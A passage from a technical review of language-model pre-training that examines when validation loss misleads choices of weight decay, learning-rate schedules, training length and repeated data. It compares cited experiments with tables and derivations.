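| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 210 billion | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

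In four of the five groups, the best weight decay after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest validation loss. In the 4-billion-parameter group the two were the same, but that group included only three values. In two groups, the best value after fine-tuning was the largest one tried, so the true optimum there may be higher.

Validation loss and performance after fine-tuning conflict most clearly in the last group. The model with a weight decay of 0.1, which Bordt and Pawelczyk compared with a second run, had a validation loss of 2.6088. The loss was 2.6208 at a weight decay of 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0, the latter 3.7% higher than at 0.1, which is a large gap for a hyperparameter search. But the models with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 both did better after fine-tuning than the model with 0.1. Testing the base models on benchmarks would not have revealed this, because average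 accuracy on five benchmarks also worsened as weight decay rose, from 61% at 0.1 to 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0.

Loss still helped rule out bad settings. A weight decay of 10 raised the loss sharply, and Han and colleagues claim a benefit from higher weight decay only among models with reasonable loss. Within most groups, models with lower loss also tended to do better after fine-tuning. But no group had more than ten models, and leaving out a single model could change the sign of the correlation.

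Han and colleagues trained nine more OLMo-2 models on 30 billion tokens, one for each combination of three learning rates and three weight decays. At every learning rate, the models with higher weight decay did better after fine-tuning.

### Learning-rate decay

Lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run nearly always lowers the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the benefit persists after fine-tuning. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on educational web text, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. One schedule kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. The others lowered it linearly, along a cosine curve, or only in the last quarter of the run, and stopped either at zero or at a tenth of the peak. The smaller models saw about 350 billion tokens. The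 paper reports 500 billion for the larger ones, although its step count and batch size imply about a trillion.

They then fine-tuned every model on the Tulu 3 mixture, an open collection of instructions with answers, and averaged its scores on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two responses to an instruction; TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; and MMLU. The table shows the constant schedule and the three that decayed to zero. The base score is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks before fine-tuning.

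| Schedule | 1B loss | 1B base score | 1B fine-tuned | 8B loss | 8B base score | 8B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Decay in the last quarter | 2.360 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 2.005 | 67.1 | 53.6 |
| Linear decay | 2.376 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 1.992 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Cosine decay | 2.376 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 2.000 | 64.8 | 53.8 |

At both model sizes, the constant learning-rate schedule had by far the highest loss but the best score after fine-tuning. It beat the best of the six decaying schedules by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model with a constant rate also beat the linear and cosine models before fine-tuning, although its loss was about 6% higher, so fine-tuning does not explain all of the mismatch between loss and score.

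Among the six decaying schedules alone, ordering by loss matched ordering by fine-tuned score for 13 of the 15 pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, but for only 5 of 14 pairs at 1 billion (one pair had equal losses). The scores are so close together that either count could be partly luck. Still, the 8-billion results suggest that loss may be a fair guide for choosing between schedules that end at similarly low learning rates, and a poor one when one schedule ends at a high rate.

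A second experiment added mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully selected text between pre-training and fine-tuning. Base models had the lowest loss when the learning rate stayed constant during pre-training and fell to zero during mid-training. At 8 billion parameters, this schedule gave a loss of 1.907, compared with 2.009 for a constant rate throughout. The two models then solved similar shares of GSM8K problems, 53.9% and 52.8%. After instruction fine-tuning, the first solved 34.5% and the second 54.7%. The prompts contained eight solved examples before fine-tuning and one afterwards, so the scores before and after are not directly comparable, but the change was the same for both models.

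The third experiment trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens. The decaying schedules again did slightly better before fine-tuning. Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak gave a loss 0.031 lower than the constant rate and an average base score of 62.2, compared with 60.7. After fine-tuning, the constant rate scored higher, at 50.4 compared with 49.3.

### The peak learning rate

Loss may also be a poor guide to how high the learning rate should go. Zeng and colleagues found that base models trained at the highest rate in their sweep did better after fine-tuning despite a higher loss, and Yandex raised its predicted learning rate after switching to validation text on which loss agreed better with benchmarks. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a large effect of learning rate in a side experiment for Meta's series of models with fewer than a billion parameters.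 They pre-trained a model at four peak learning rates on about a trillion tokens each, with a batch of about 2 million tokens, and then gave each version the same mid-training. RankMe, the third column, measures how many directions a model's output representations spread over.

| Peak learning rate | MMLU after pre-training | RankMe after pre-training | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
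| 0.004 | 27.92 | 21.98 | 36.31 |
| 0.002 | 27.67 | 20.19 | 33.95 |
| 0.001 | 26.87 | 14.22 | 29.02 |
| 0.0004 | 27.50 | 7.81 | 27.55 |

Before mid-training, the four models' MMLU scores were within about a point of each other. Afterwards they differed by almost nine points, and their order followed the learning rate exactly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy after pre-training does not predict later results. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. All four base models scored barely above that, so the benchmark was too hard to show any difference that already existed.

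This experiment is weak evidence against validation loss, because Zhao and colleagues do not report the losses. StepFun's formula, which was fitted to loss alone, gives a learning rate of about 0.0034 for a 950-million-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and a higher rate for smaller models. The 0.0034 figure is close to the rate that did best in this experiment, although the formula also gives a batch size about twice theirs. A developer who followed the loss might therefore have chosen well. The experiment does show that a benchmark on which models score near chance is a bad substitute for loss.

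### Pre-training for longer

Budget usually determines the length of pre-training, which is the same for every candidate in a hyperparameter search. But length provides another case in which a better base model becomes a worse fine-tuned one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model improved on every benchmark until the run ended at 3 trillion tokens.

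Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pre-training on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval and about 2 points lower on ARC than the one at 2.3 trillion, and overall it was back at the level of a checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. Fine-tuning on Tulu data gave a similar decline. When they instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with longer pre-training, but the models lost more of their other abilities.

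The checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell throughout, so the later ones had also trained at a lower rate. Springer and colleagues note this confound, and the results of Yano and colleagues make it more serious, since a lower final rate alone may hurt fine-tuning. To remove it, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on budgets of 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero in every run.

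Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these models at a range of learning rates and measured loss on both the original web text and the new task. With each 30-million-parameter model at its best fine-tuning rate, longer pre-training eventually worsened the loss on web text for four of the six tasks shown, and the loss on the task itself for two. They did not observe this effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models at pre-training budgets of up to 3 trillion tokens.

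### Why a lower loss could make fine-tuning harder

The most common explanation is the sharpness, the opposite of flatness, of the minimum that pre-training reaches. Fine-tuning changes the parameters from θ to θ + Δ, and a Taylor expansion gives the effect on the pre-training loss:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. Near the end of a long run the gradient is small, so the last term dominates. The same change in the parameters therefore raises the loss more where the curvature is greater, and the model forgets more of what it learned in pre-training.

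The learning rate limits how sharp the minimum can be. In a direction with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last and the parameters leave that minimum. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most about 2/η. (The exact limit differs for the optimizers used in language models, which rescale the step for each parameter.) As the learning rate decays, the limit rises and the parameters can move into sharper regions where the loss is lower.

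Yano and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and found it two to three times higher after training with learning rate decay than with a constant learning rate. Among their seven 1-billion-parameter models, sharper ones scored lower after fine-tuning (r = −0.709). With only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is suggestive at best, and it does not show that sharpness caused the lower scores.

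Watts, Li and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed sharpness directly, using an optimizer that steers training towards flat regions. It computes each update at a point a short distance from the current parameters, in the direction that raises the loss most. They compared it with AdamW, the standard optimizer, in more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs on models with 20 million to 150 million parameters.

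When both models were fine-tuned on code to the same level of performance, loss on the pre-training text rose by 0.1 for the sharpness-aware model and by 0.5 for the AdamW one. The advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared base models with equal loss. Higher peak learning rates and a late, short decay also gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, even when the base model's loss was slightly worse. The comparison with AdamW is the best evidence that sharpness matters, though changing the optimizer may have affected other properties of the models.

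Sharpness at the minimum does not fully explain the damage from fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation above held for very small changes to the parameters, but that the loss rose much more than it predicted for changes as large as those in fine-tuning. They propose a broader property, sensitivity, which is how much the loss rises after a change of a given size. They measured it in their small models by adding random noise to the parameters and by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. The same noise or fine-tuning did steadily more damage as the number of pre-training tokens grew.

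They also prove why this can happen in a simple two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that feature n has strength σₙ, the network has dimension d, and noise of variance γ² is added to each weight. Learning the feature changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

The feature lowers the loss by σₙ² but adds 2dγ²σₙ because the noise can now act in another direction. If 2dγ² is 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 can still lower the noisy loss by up to 0.2. A feature of strength 0.05 raises it by at least 0.0025, although it lowers the loss without noise. Beyond some point, further pre-training therefore improves the base model but harms the modified one. Springer and colleagues conjecture that real language models become more sensitive in a similar way, but the proof covers only the linear network.

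A third explanation concerns the rank of a model's representations, the number of independent directions they use. RankMe takes the singular values of a model's output representations, divides each by their sum to get shares pₖ, and computes

RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Representations spread evenly over eight directions would score 8. The score of 7.81 at the lowest learning rate in the *MobileLLM-R1* experiment therefore means the model used the equivalent of about eight directions, compared with 22 at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a wider spread leaves more for later training to build on. They measured the rank, but their evidence linking it to later results comes from four models, and they describe the study as preliminary.

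Han and colleagues found that higher weight decay lowered the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, by about half at a weight decay of 1.0. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned the rank of representations rather than weights, but it makes "higher rank is better" too simple a rule. Higher weight decay also made it easier for a simple linear classifier to read the sentiment or topic of a text from the model's internal representations, and it narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Han and colleagues measured all three effects, but they call the connection with fine-tuning correlational because they could not change one effect while holding the others fixed.

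### Testing the case

A base model at a sharp minimum may need a smaller fine-tuning learning rate than one at a flat minimum. Using the same rate for all models could then make the model at the sharp minimum look less capable than it is, so it matters whether each study tuned the rate separately for each model.

| Study | Pre-training setting varied | Learning rate after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
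| Han and colleagues | Weight decay | Fixed for models of the same size; swept in one group |
| Yano and colleagues | Learning-rate decay | Tuned for each base model on AlpacaEval |
| Zhao and colleagues | Peak learning rate | Same mid-training recipe for every model |
| Springer and colleagues | Length of pre-training | Tuned for each checkpoint on the fine-tuning task |
| Watts and colleagues | Optimizer, peak rate and decay | Swept for each model, comparing the full range of results |

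Han and colleagues tested 27 combinations of fine-tuning learning rate, weight decay and batch size on two datasets. Models pre-trained with higher weight decay still performed better after fine-tuning when each base model used its own best combination. But they ran this sweep on the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, where validation loss and fine-tuned performance disagreed only mildly. For the models trained on 210 billion tokens, where the disagreement was clearest, they used a single fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001. The model with the lowest loss might have matched the others at a different rate.

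Yano and colleagues did tune the learning rate for each base model, though some of the rates they selected, such as 0.0003, are missing from their list of rates tried. A bigger weakness is that they tuned on AlpacaEval and then counted it as one of the scores. Springer and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to measure instruction following. Both groups used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, comparing each model's answers with those of a small reference model. Judge models can favour longer or more polished answers, so a higher win rate does not necessarily mean a gain in capability.

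*Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* makes six comparisons across model sizes, token budgets and training with or without mid-training. The constant learning rate had the best average score in all six, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, and it still comes first in all six if AlpacaEval is left out. Its leads in single comparisons are often within the noise. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, the constant rate led by 1.4 points at 1 billion parameters, but the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.4 points. Six wins out of six against several alternatives are much harder to explain by chance.

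The gains were uneven across tasks, however. In the first experiment, the constant rate ranked fourth of seven on MMLU at both sizes. In the mid-training experiment at 8 billion parameters, it led the best decaying schedule by 7.4 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 6.6 points on MMLU, a gap too large to be noise on a test with that many questions. A developer who cares mainly about factual knowledge might prefer to decay the rate.

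The largest remaining uncertainty is whether the effect fades with model size. The biggest models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, and the results are mixed. The harm from longer pre-training did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, and the two ways of choosing weight decay agreed at 4 billion. But the benefit of a constant learning rate was larger at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Han and colleagues expect that, in very large models or very long runs, a much lower loss may be worth more than extra plasticity.

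### Choosing by results after fine-tuning

A learning-rate sweep can take this into account and still use validation loss. The developer trains the usual grid of proxy models and discards every setting with a clearly bad loss. The developer then fine-tunes the models from several of the remaining settings with the same procedure, including the same search over fine-tuning learning rates, and chooses the setting whose model does best on the tasks the finished model is for.

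The right loss cut-off for discarding settings depends on which hyperparameter varies. In the longest runs by Han and colleagues, the best weight decay had a loss 0.5% above the minimum, so a cut-off of 1% would have kept it. In the pre-training runs by Yano and colleagues, the constant learning rate had a loss 2% to 6% above the minimum, so the same cut-off would have removed it. It makes sense to apply the cut-off separately to each learning rate schedule and to favour candidates with a higher learning rate or weight decay than the values that minimise loss, since nearly all the evidence supports higher values. A developer who lowers the learning rate only in a final phase can also save and fine-tune the checkpoint from just before that phase. This requires no extra pre-training, although the checkpoint will have been trained on less text.

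For models of one size, the extra training cost is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a developer keeps k of the n settings in the grid and fine-tunes each at r learning rates, the extra cost as a share of the sweep is

(k × r × F) / (n × D)

where F is the number of tokens in one fine-tuning run and D is the number in one pre-training run. The Tulu 3 mixture used for *MobileLLM-R1* has 866,000 samples. At no more than 4,096 tokens each, one pass over it is at most 3.5 billion tokens. With a grid of 15 settings trained on 100 billion tokens each, keeping four and fine-tuning them at five rates adds at most 71 billion tokens to 1.5 trillion, or 4.7%. With proxy models trained on only 30 billion tokens, the same procedure adds up to 16%. Repeating every fine-tuning run with three random seeds would triple these figures.

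Fine-tuning takes much longer on long reasoning data. Zhao and colleagues needed about two hours on 128 GPUs for general instruction fine-tuning, around 1% of the eight to ten days that pre-training took. Fine-tuning on 6.2 million reasoning samples took about two and a half days, a quarter to a third of the pre-training time. A developer building a reasoning model would have to compare candidates on a small part of that data and assume that they would rank the same way on the full set.

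Fine-tuned scores are much noisier than loss, so comparing models on them takes many test questions. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the questions, a paired test needs about 4,000 questions for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. When the scores cannot separate two candidates, the one with the lower loss is the sensible choice.

The result must also carry over from the proxy models to the full-size one. The power laws that developers use for loss are hard to fit to noisy scores, so developers could instead measure the gap between the best setting after fine-tuning and the one with the lowest loss, then apply the same correction at full size. But in Han and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay after fine-tuning was 1.7 to 3 times the loss-minimising one in four groups and equal to it in the fifth, so a single correction factor may not work.

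## Training on tokens the model already predicts well

Validation loss and capability can also diverge before fine-tuning, when a model trains on text it already predicts well. Models train on such text late in a long run, when data is repeated, and when developers continue pre-training from an existing model. A token to which the model already gives a high probability adds little to an update but counts as much as any other token in the average loss.

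### The gradient from a single token

At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k). If the text continues with token c, the loss at that position is

ℓ = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σ exp(z_k)

and its derivatives are

∂ℓ/∂z_c = −(1 − p_c)
∂ℓ/∂z_j = p_j, for every other token j

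Gradient descent pushes the correct token's logit up with strength 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability the model assigns to that token, and pushes the other logits down with strengths that add up to the same amount. Backpropagation carries these values back to the parameters, so the gradient from this position's loss scales with 1 − p_c.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Size of the gradient on its logit |
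|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

A token that the model predicts with probability 0.1 produces a gradient on its own logit 90 times as large as one predicted with probability 0.99. The average loss doesn't show this difference. Suppose that 90% of the tokens in a validation set have a loss of 0.05 and the other 10% have a loss of 5. The mean is 0.545, and the high-loss tokens account for 92% of it. Predicting all the low-loss tokens perfectly would lower the mean by only 0.045.

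Suppose a developer compares two learning rates on this text. Rate A lowers the loss on the familiar tokens from 0.05 to 0.025. Rate B leaves that loss unchanged but lowers the loss on one in twenty of the difficult tokens from 5 to 0.5. Both rates lower the validation loss to the same value, 0.5225. But rate A only raises the probability of tokens the model already predicted with about 95% probability, while with rate B the model learns to predict tokens it used to miss.

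Small gains on tokens the model already predicts well still have some value when it writes long answers. If a solution has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.001 each, the model has a 37% chance of writing exactly that solution. Halving the loss raises the chance to 61%. This matters most where one small mistake makes the answer wrong, as in a long calculation.

Some difficult tokens are not worth learning either. A telephone number or an unknown surname has a high loss and a large gradient, but nothing in the earlier text predicts it, so the gradients from many such tokens mostly cancel out. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (2025) gives some evidence that the most surprising text is not the most useful. It continued the pre-training of the base model Qwen3-14B on text chosen by its perplexity, then tested the model on medical questions. The base model scored 41.3% on DiagnosisArena.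 Continued pre-training raised the score to 45.7% with high-perplexity text, 56.4% with either low-perplexity or randomly chosen text, and 61.1% with text selected for a perplexity in between.

The other four benchmarks support this less well. High-perplexity text did best on two of them, and on a third the in-between selection led by 5.3 points, which is equivalent to one extra correct answer out of 19.

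### Loss curves of individual tokens

Two studies followed individual tokens through training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity from a given checkpoint to the end of the run, then sorted tokens into those that were improving, getting worse or stagnating. A token counted as stagnating if its perplexity began and ended within 5% of its average. About 60% of tokens fell into one of the three groups.

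The share of tokens that had stagnated grew during training. These tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also stagnated in larger models, but many that had stagnated in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in smaller ones. A larger model therefore has less left to learn from the same text. However, the criterion for stagnation is lack of change, so it also includes tokens that the model predicts badly throughout training.

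Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, gave a more exact description. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed text and recorded the loss on each validation token at successive checkpoints. The average fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stayed high, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. They fitted each curve with

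ℓᵢ(t) ≈ ℓᵢ,end + Δᵢ × [1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))]

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constant Δᵢ is the size of the drop, about 0.8 nats for a typical token, λᵢ is its sharpness, and τᵢ is the time at which it happens. When the researchers repeated the run with different random seeds, the same tokens dropped at about the same times.

The drops in token loss had almost the same shape in every kind of text, so the slope of the average loss depends mainly on how many tokens' losses are dropping at once. Most drop early, and the number dropping at once declines roughly as a power law. On average, losses dropped first on general web text, books and papers, then on mathematics, and last on reasoning, question-answering and code. They also dropped late on rare tokens and on tokens that depend on long stretches of earlier text.

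This pattern gives some reason to trust validation loss. When loss falls late in a run, the model is often learning code and reasoning, which benchmarks test. But loss is falling on relatively few tokens at that stage, so a small change across the many tokens the model already predicts well can outweigh those gains in the average.

Wang and colleagues used the same measurements to speed up training. They estimated when a 290-million-parameter reference model learned each of a billion candidate tokens, and gave more weight to samples whose token losses dropped between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they continued training from step 2,000 on the reweighted text, validation loss fell 11% faster. Predicting each sample's future loss and adjusting the weights throughout a run gave a speed-up of about 12%. Both tests measured success by validation loss, so they show that training on unfamiliar but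 learnable text lowers loss efficiently, but not how much capability it adds.

### Rising loss with rising accuracy

When a model trains repeatedly on the same data, it gradually learns to predict every training token, including names and numbers that it can only memorise. The gradient 1 − p shrinks but never reaches zero, so each further pass pushes the probabilities of these tokens closer to 1, and the model tends to become overconfident on new text too.

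Overconfidence can raise validation loss without changing which tokens the model chooses. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and is right 90% of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.325. If it gives the same choice a probability of 0.99, the loss is close to zero when it is right but 4.6 when it is wrong, and the average rises to 0.470 even though the model is still right 90% of the time.

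In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a standard autoregressive model with a billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens, to compare it with diffusion models. Its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving even after its validation loss began to rise.

The reason is that a multiple-choice answer depends on the difference between the losses on the options, not on their level. With two options, the probability that the model gives the right one, relative to the wrong one, is

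P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_wrong − ℓ_right)))

Suppose that a model's loss is 2.0 on the right answer and 2.1 on the wrong one. Between the two, the model gives the right answer a probability of 52%. After more passes over the data, the losses are 3.0 and 4.0. The model now predicts both answers less well, but the right one's probability between the two has risen to 73%.

Ni and colleagues observed this pattern on average across benchmark questions. Once the model began to overfit, the loss on right and wrong answers rose together, but the gap between them kept widening. Xia and colleagues had seen a similar gap grow in the OPT models, on 74 multiple-choice tasks, while validation loss was still falling. In those models, perplexity predicted accuracy well regardless of model size. The gap can therefore widen whether validation loss is rising or falling.

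When training repeats data, the likelihood of the correct answer can mislead developers who use it as a less noisy substitute for accuracy. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, that likelihood fell while the model answered more questions correctly. Developers who want a smoother measure than accuracy during such training should use the gap in likelihood between right and wrong answers.

A billion-parameter autoregressive model trained on 1 billion repeated tokens reached only 41% on HellaSwag and 29% on MMLU. Guessing gives 25% on both, so the MMLU gains occurred close to chance. The researchers used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and took their settings from common practice instead of tuning them for repeated data. Kim and colleagues removed much of the overfitting in their own repeated-data runs by raising weight decay, and their loss and benchmark error then improved together. Poor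 settings may therefore be part of the reason loss and accuracy rose together.

In some cases, higher validation loss did go with lower benchmark accuracy. When Ni and colleagues enlarged an autoregressive model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters while holding the data at 1 billion tokens, it overfitted more and did worse on the benchmarks too. With only 500 million tokens and 192 passes, accuracy also fell eventually, but long after loss had begun to rise, so stopping at the first rise in loss would have cut off useful training.

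*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that when several models were trained on 100 million tokens, loss increased at 200 passes over the data and then fell again with more. The paper leaves most of these runs out of its scaling fits because its formula assumes that loss only falls as the number of passes grows.

Overconfidence might mislead a developer who uses validation loss to choose between finished models. Ni and colleagues trained models on low-, medium- and high-quality web text, each for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Benchmark scores improved with quality, but the medium-quality run had the lowest validation loss. They attribute this mismatch to overconfidence, but it could also arise because they measured loss on C4, a general web collection that may resemble the medium-quality text more than the high-quality text.

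### Choosing a batch size for repeated data

The upturn in loss mainly matters for deciding when to stop a run. Loss was a better guide for choosing hyperparameters in the study by Min, who tuned learning rate, weight decay and the number of passes separately for each batch size on a pool of 1 billion tokens. Validation loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 sequences for models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For the largest model, it was 2.977 at 64 sequences and 3.124 at 512.

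The batch size with the lowest validation loss also scored best on most of Min's benchmarks. This does not contradict the results of Ni and colleagues, because Min benchmarked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at each batch size, so any later improvement in accuracy could not affect her result. The agreement she found between loss and benchmarks therefore applies to models that stop training when their validation loss is lowest.

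Two of her ordinary runs, which made the same number of updates, hint at what this leaves out. One used a batch of 512, passed over the data 12 times and reached a loss of 3.091. The other used a batch of 1,024, passed over the data 24 times and reached 3.122. Despite its higher loss, the second scored 2.5 points higher on HellaSwag, at 43.2%, although the average over eight benchmarks was nearly the same (45.6% against 45.7%). This is weak evidence for a general gain from more passes, but it fits the pattern that Ni and colleagues describe.

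Her results also show that training loss is unsuitable for this choice. Late in training, batch sizes of 16 and 512 both had lower training loss than a batch size of 64 but higher validation loss. A developer who followed training loss would have rejected 64, the best batch size.

The fitted formulas for batch size have the same limitation. The DeepSeek formula was fitted to runs that used each token once. For the computation used by the best 1.5-billion-parameter run, it gives a batch of 1.23 million tokens, 4.7 times the size that Min found best. Small batches probably slow memorisation because their gradients are noisier.

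A model also takes longer to learn what it can from repeated text when the text is rearranged for each pass. At a batch size of 512, Min obtained a loss of 3.205 when the model saw identical sequences in every pass, 3.124 when she shuffled the sequences, and 3.064 when she shuffled the documents and cut them into new sequences each time. The last method raised the best number of passes from 8 to 24.

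### Repeated text and the recall of facts

Yandex went further and changed the wording. It picked encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to an internal set of factual questions, then briefly continued a model's pre-training on different versions of those pages. Every version came from the same pages, so the comparison shows how well the model learned the facts rather than whether the facts were in the data.

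Some versions turned a page into questions with answers. Others restated the facts in a new context or style. For example, a plain statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 might become a riverboat guide's commentary or an entry in an old chronicle.

| Training text | Score on the factual questions |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5% |
| Questions with answers only | 59.6% |
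| Rewrites only | 61.8% |
| Original pages and questions | 62.7% |
| Original pages and rewrites | 64.1% |
| Original pages, questions and rewrites | 66.4% |

Adding both questions and rewrites to the original text gained 6.9 points over repetition alone. Training on questions alone added just 0.1 points, which suggests that the gain did not come only from learning the question format.

The gradient argument may explain this result. After several passes over the same page, the model gives "1703" a high probability because it recognises the words before it. The token then contributes almost no gradient, although the model may still be unable to answer a question about when the city was founded. A rewrite puts different words before the date, so the model gives it a lower probability and the token contributes a larger gradient again. Yandex reports only scores for this comparison, not token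 probabilities, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

The method became harder to use at scale. In a short run, the augmented text raised the score on another factual benchmark, HardMultiQA, by about 6 points. When the team mixed similar text into a much larger corpus and trained for longer, the expected gain did not appear, and some long runs scored below the short ones. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training text. More passes over the data did not fix the problem. The team then rewrote about 30% of its factual web pages, which raised the HardMultiQA score by about 3 points in a short run. A longer run with all the corpus improvements gained about 5 points.

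Validation loss on a general mixture would probably miss much of such a gain. If facts of this kind make up one token in a thousand and the model's loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats, a large improvement, the mean falls by only 0.002 nats. In repeated-data runs, choosing a different sample of training text can change the loss by that much. Qin and colleagues found that models trained on repeated and paraphrased text fall on a single curve, but a difference this small would not have been visible on it.

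### Diminishing returns late in a run

Even new text eventually teaches a model less. *ZGCM-1* (2026) documents this for an open model with 7.4 billion parameters. Its developers at Zhongguancun Academy tested it directly at 54 checkpoints during pre-training on 4.19 trillion tokens. By about 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU. The last 1.7 trillion added only 2.6 points on MMLU and 2.0 on GSM8K, but 7.1 on HumanEval, a programming test.

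The 92% figure exaggerates the slowdown because it is measured from the start of training, when the model scored 26%, near chance. It also compares periods that differ greatly in length relative to the training before them. The last interval in the table below covers only about two-thirds of a doubling of the data, so the table shows the gain per doubling, calculated from five-checkpoint averages at each stage.

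| Benchmark | Score at about 1.0T tokens | About 2.5T | About 3.9T | Gain per doubling, 1.0T to 2.5T | Gain per doubling, 2.5T to 3.9T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 14.3 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| HumanEval | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 6.3 | 11.3 |

Measured this way, progress slowed on knowledge and school mathematics, barely changed on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and sped up on programming. The late gains in code match the order that Wang and colleagues found in individual tokens. But these tests are small. The MMLU subset has 1,425 questions, and the developers used no more than 200 for most of the other benchmarks, so a 7-point difference on HumanEval is around a dozen problems.

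The learning rate may explain part of the slowdown. The developers kept it constant at 0.0002 throughout this phase, which leaves noise in the parameters that a decay would reduce, so some further progress might have been possible without new text. They then trained on 600 billion tokens of denser material, such as reasoning and instructions, at half that rate. After the same kind of short fine-tuning, the MMLU score rose from 44% to 73%, although the later model received three passes of fine-tuning and the earlier one two. Because the familiarity of the text and the learning rate changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

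### The learning rate when training continues from an existing model

A developer who continues pre-training faces this problem from the first step, because the model already predicts much of the new text well. The AdamW optimizer largely prevents updates from shrinking when gradients are small. It divides each parameter's average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so if all the gradients become ten times smaller, the updates soon return to about the same size. On familiar text, the parameters therefore keep changing at a pace set by the learning rate, but in more random directions. Weight decay also keeps shrinking the parameters.

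A rough calculation shows how familiar text could affect a search for the learning rate. Suppose that a share f of the tokens is familiar, that a short run at learning rate η lowers the loss on unfamiliar tokens in proportion to η, and that larger steps also damage predictions on all tokens in proportion to η². The change in average loss is then

ΔL(η) = −(1 − f) × g × η + ½ × h × η²

where g measures how quickly the unfamiliar tokens improve and h measures the damage. The loss is lowest at

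η* = (1 − f) × g / h

If the share of familiar tokens rises from 50% to 90%, the learning rate that minimises average loss falls to a fifth of its previous value. At 90%, it is a tenth of g/h, the best rate for the unfamiliar tokens alone. The lower rate is right if a higher one does lasting damage to the model's predictions of familiar tokens. But if further training repairs that damage, a short search that selects for average loss picks a rate too low for learning the new material.

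The closest experiment to a test of this varied the data and the learning rate together. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) took a model trained on the Pile, raised its learning rate again, and continued training on either more text from the Pile or new text from SlimPajama. Validation loss on the Pile jumped soon after the learning rate rose. The table gives the largest increase.

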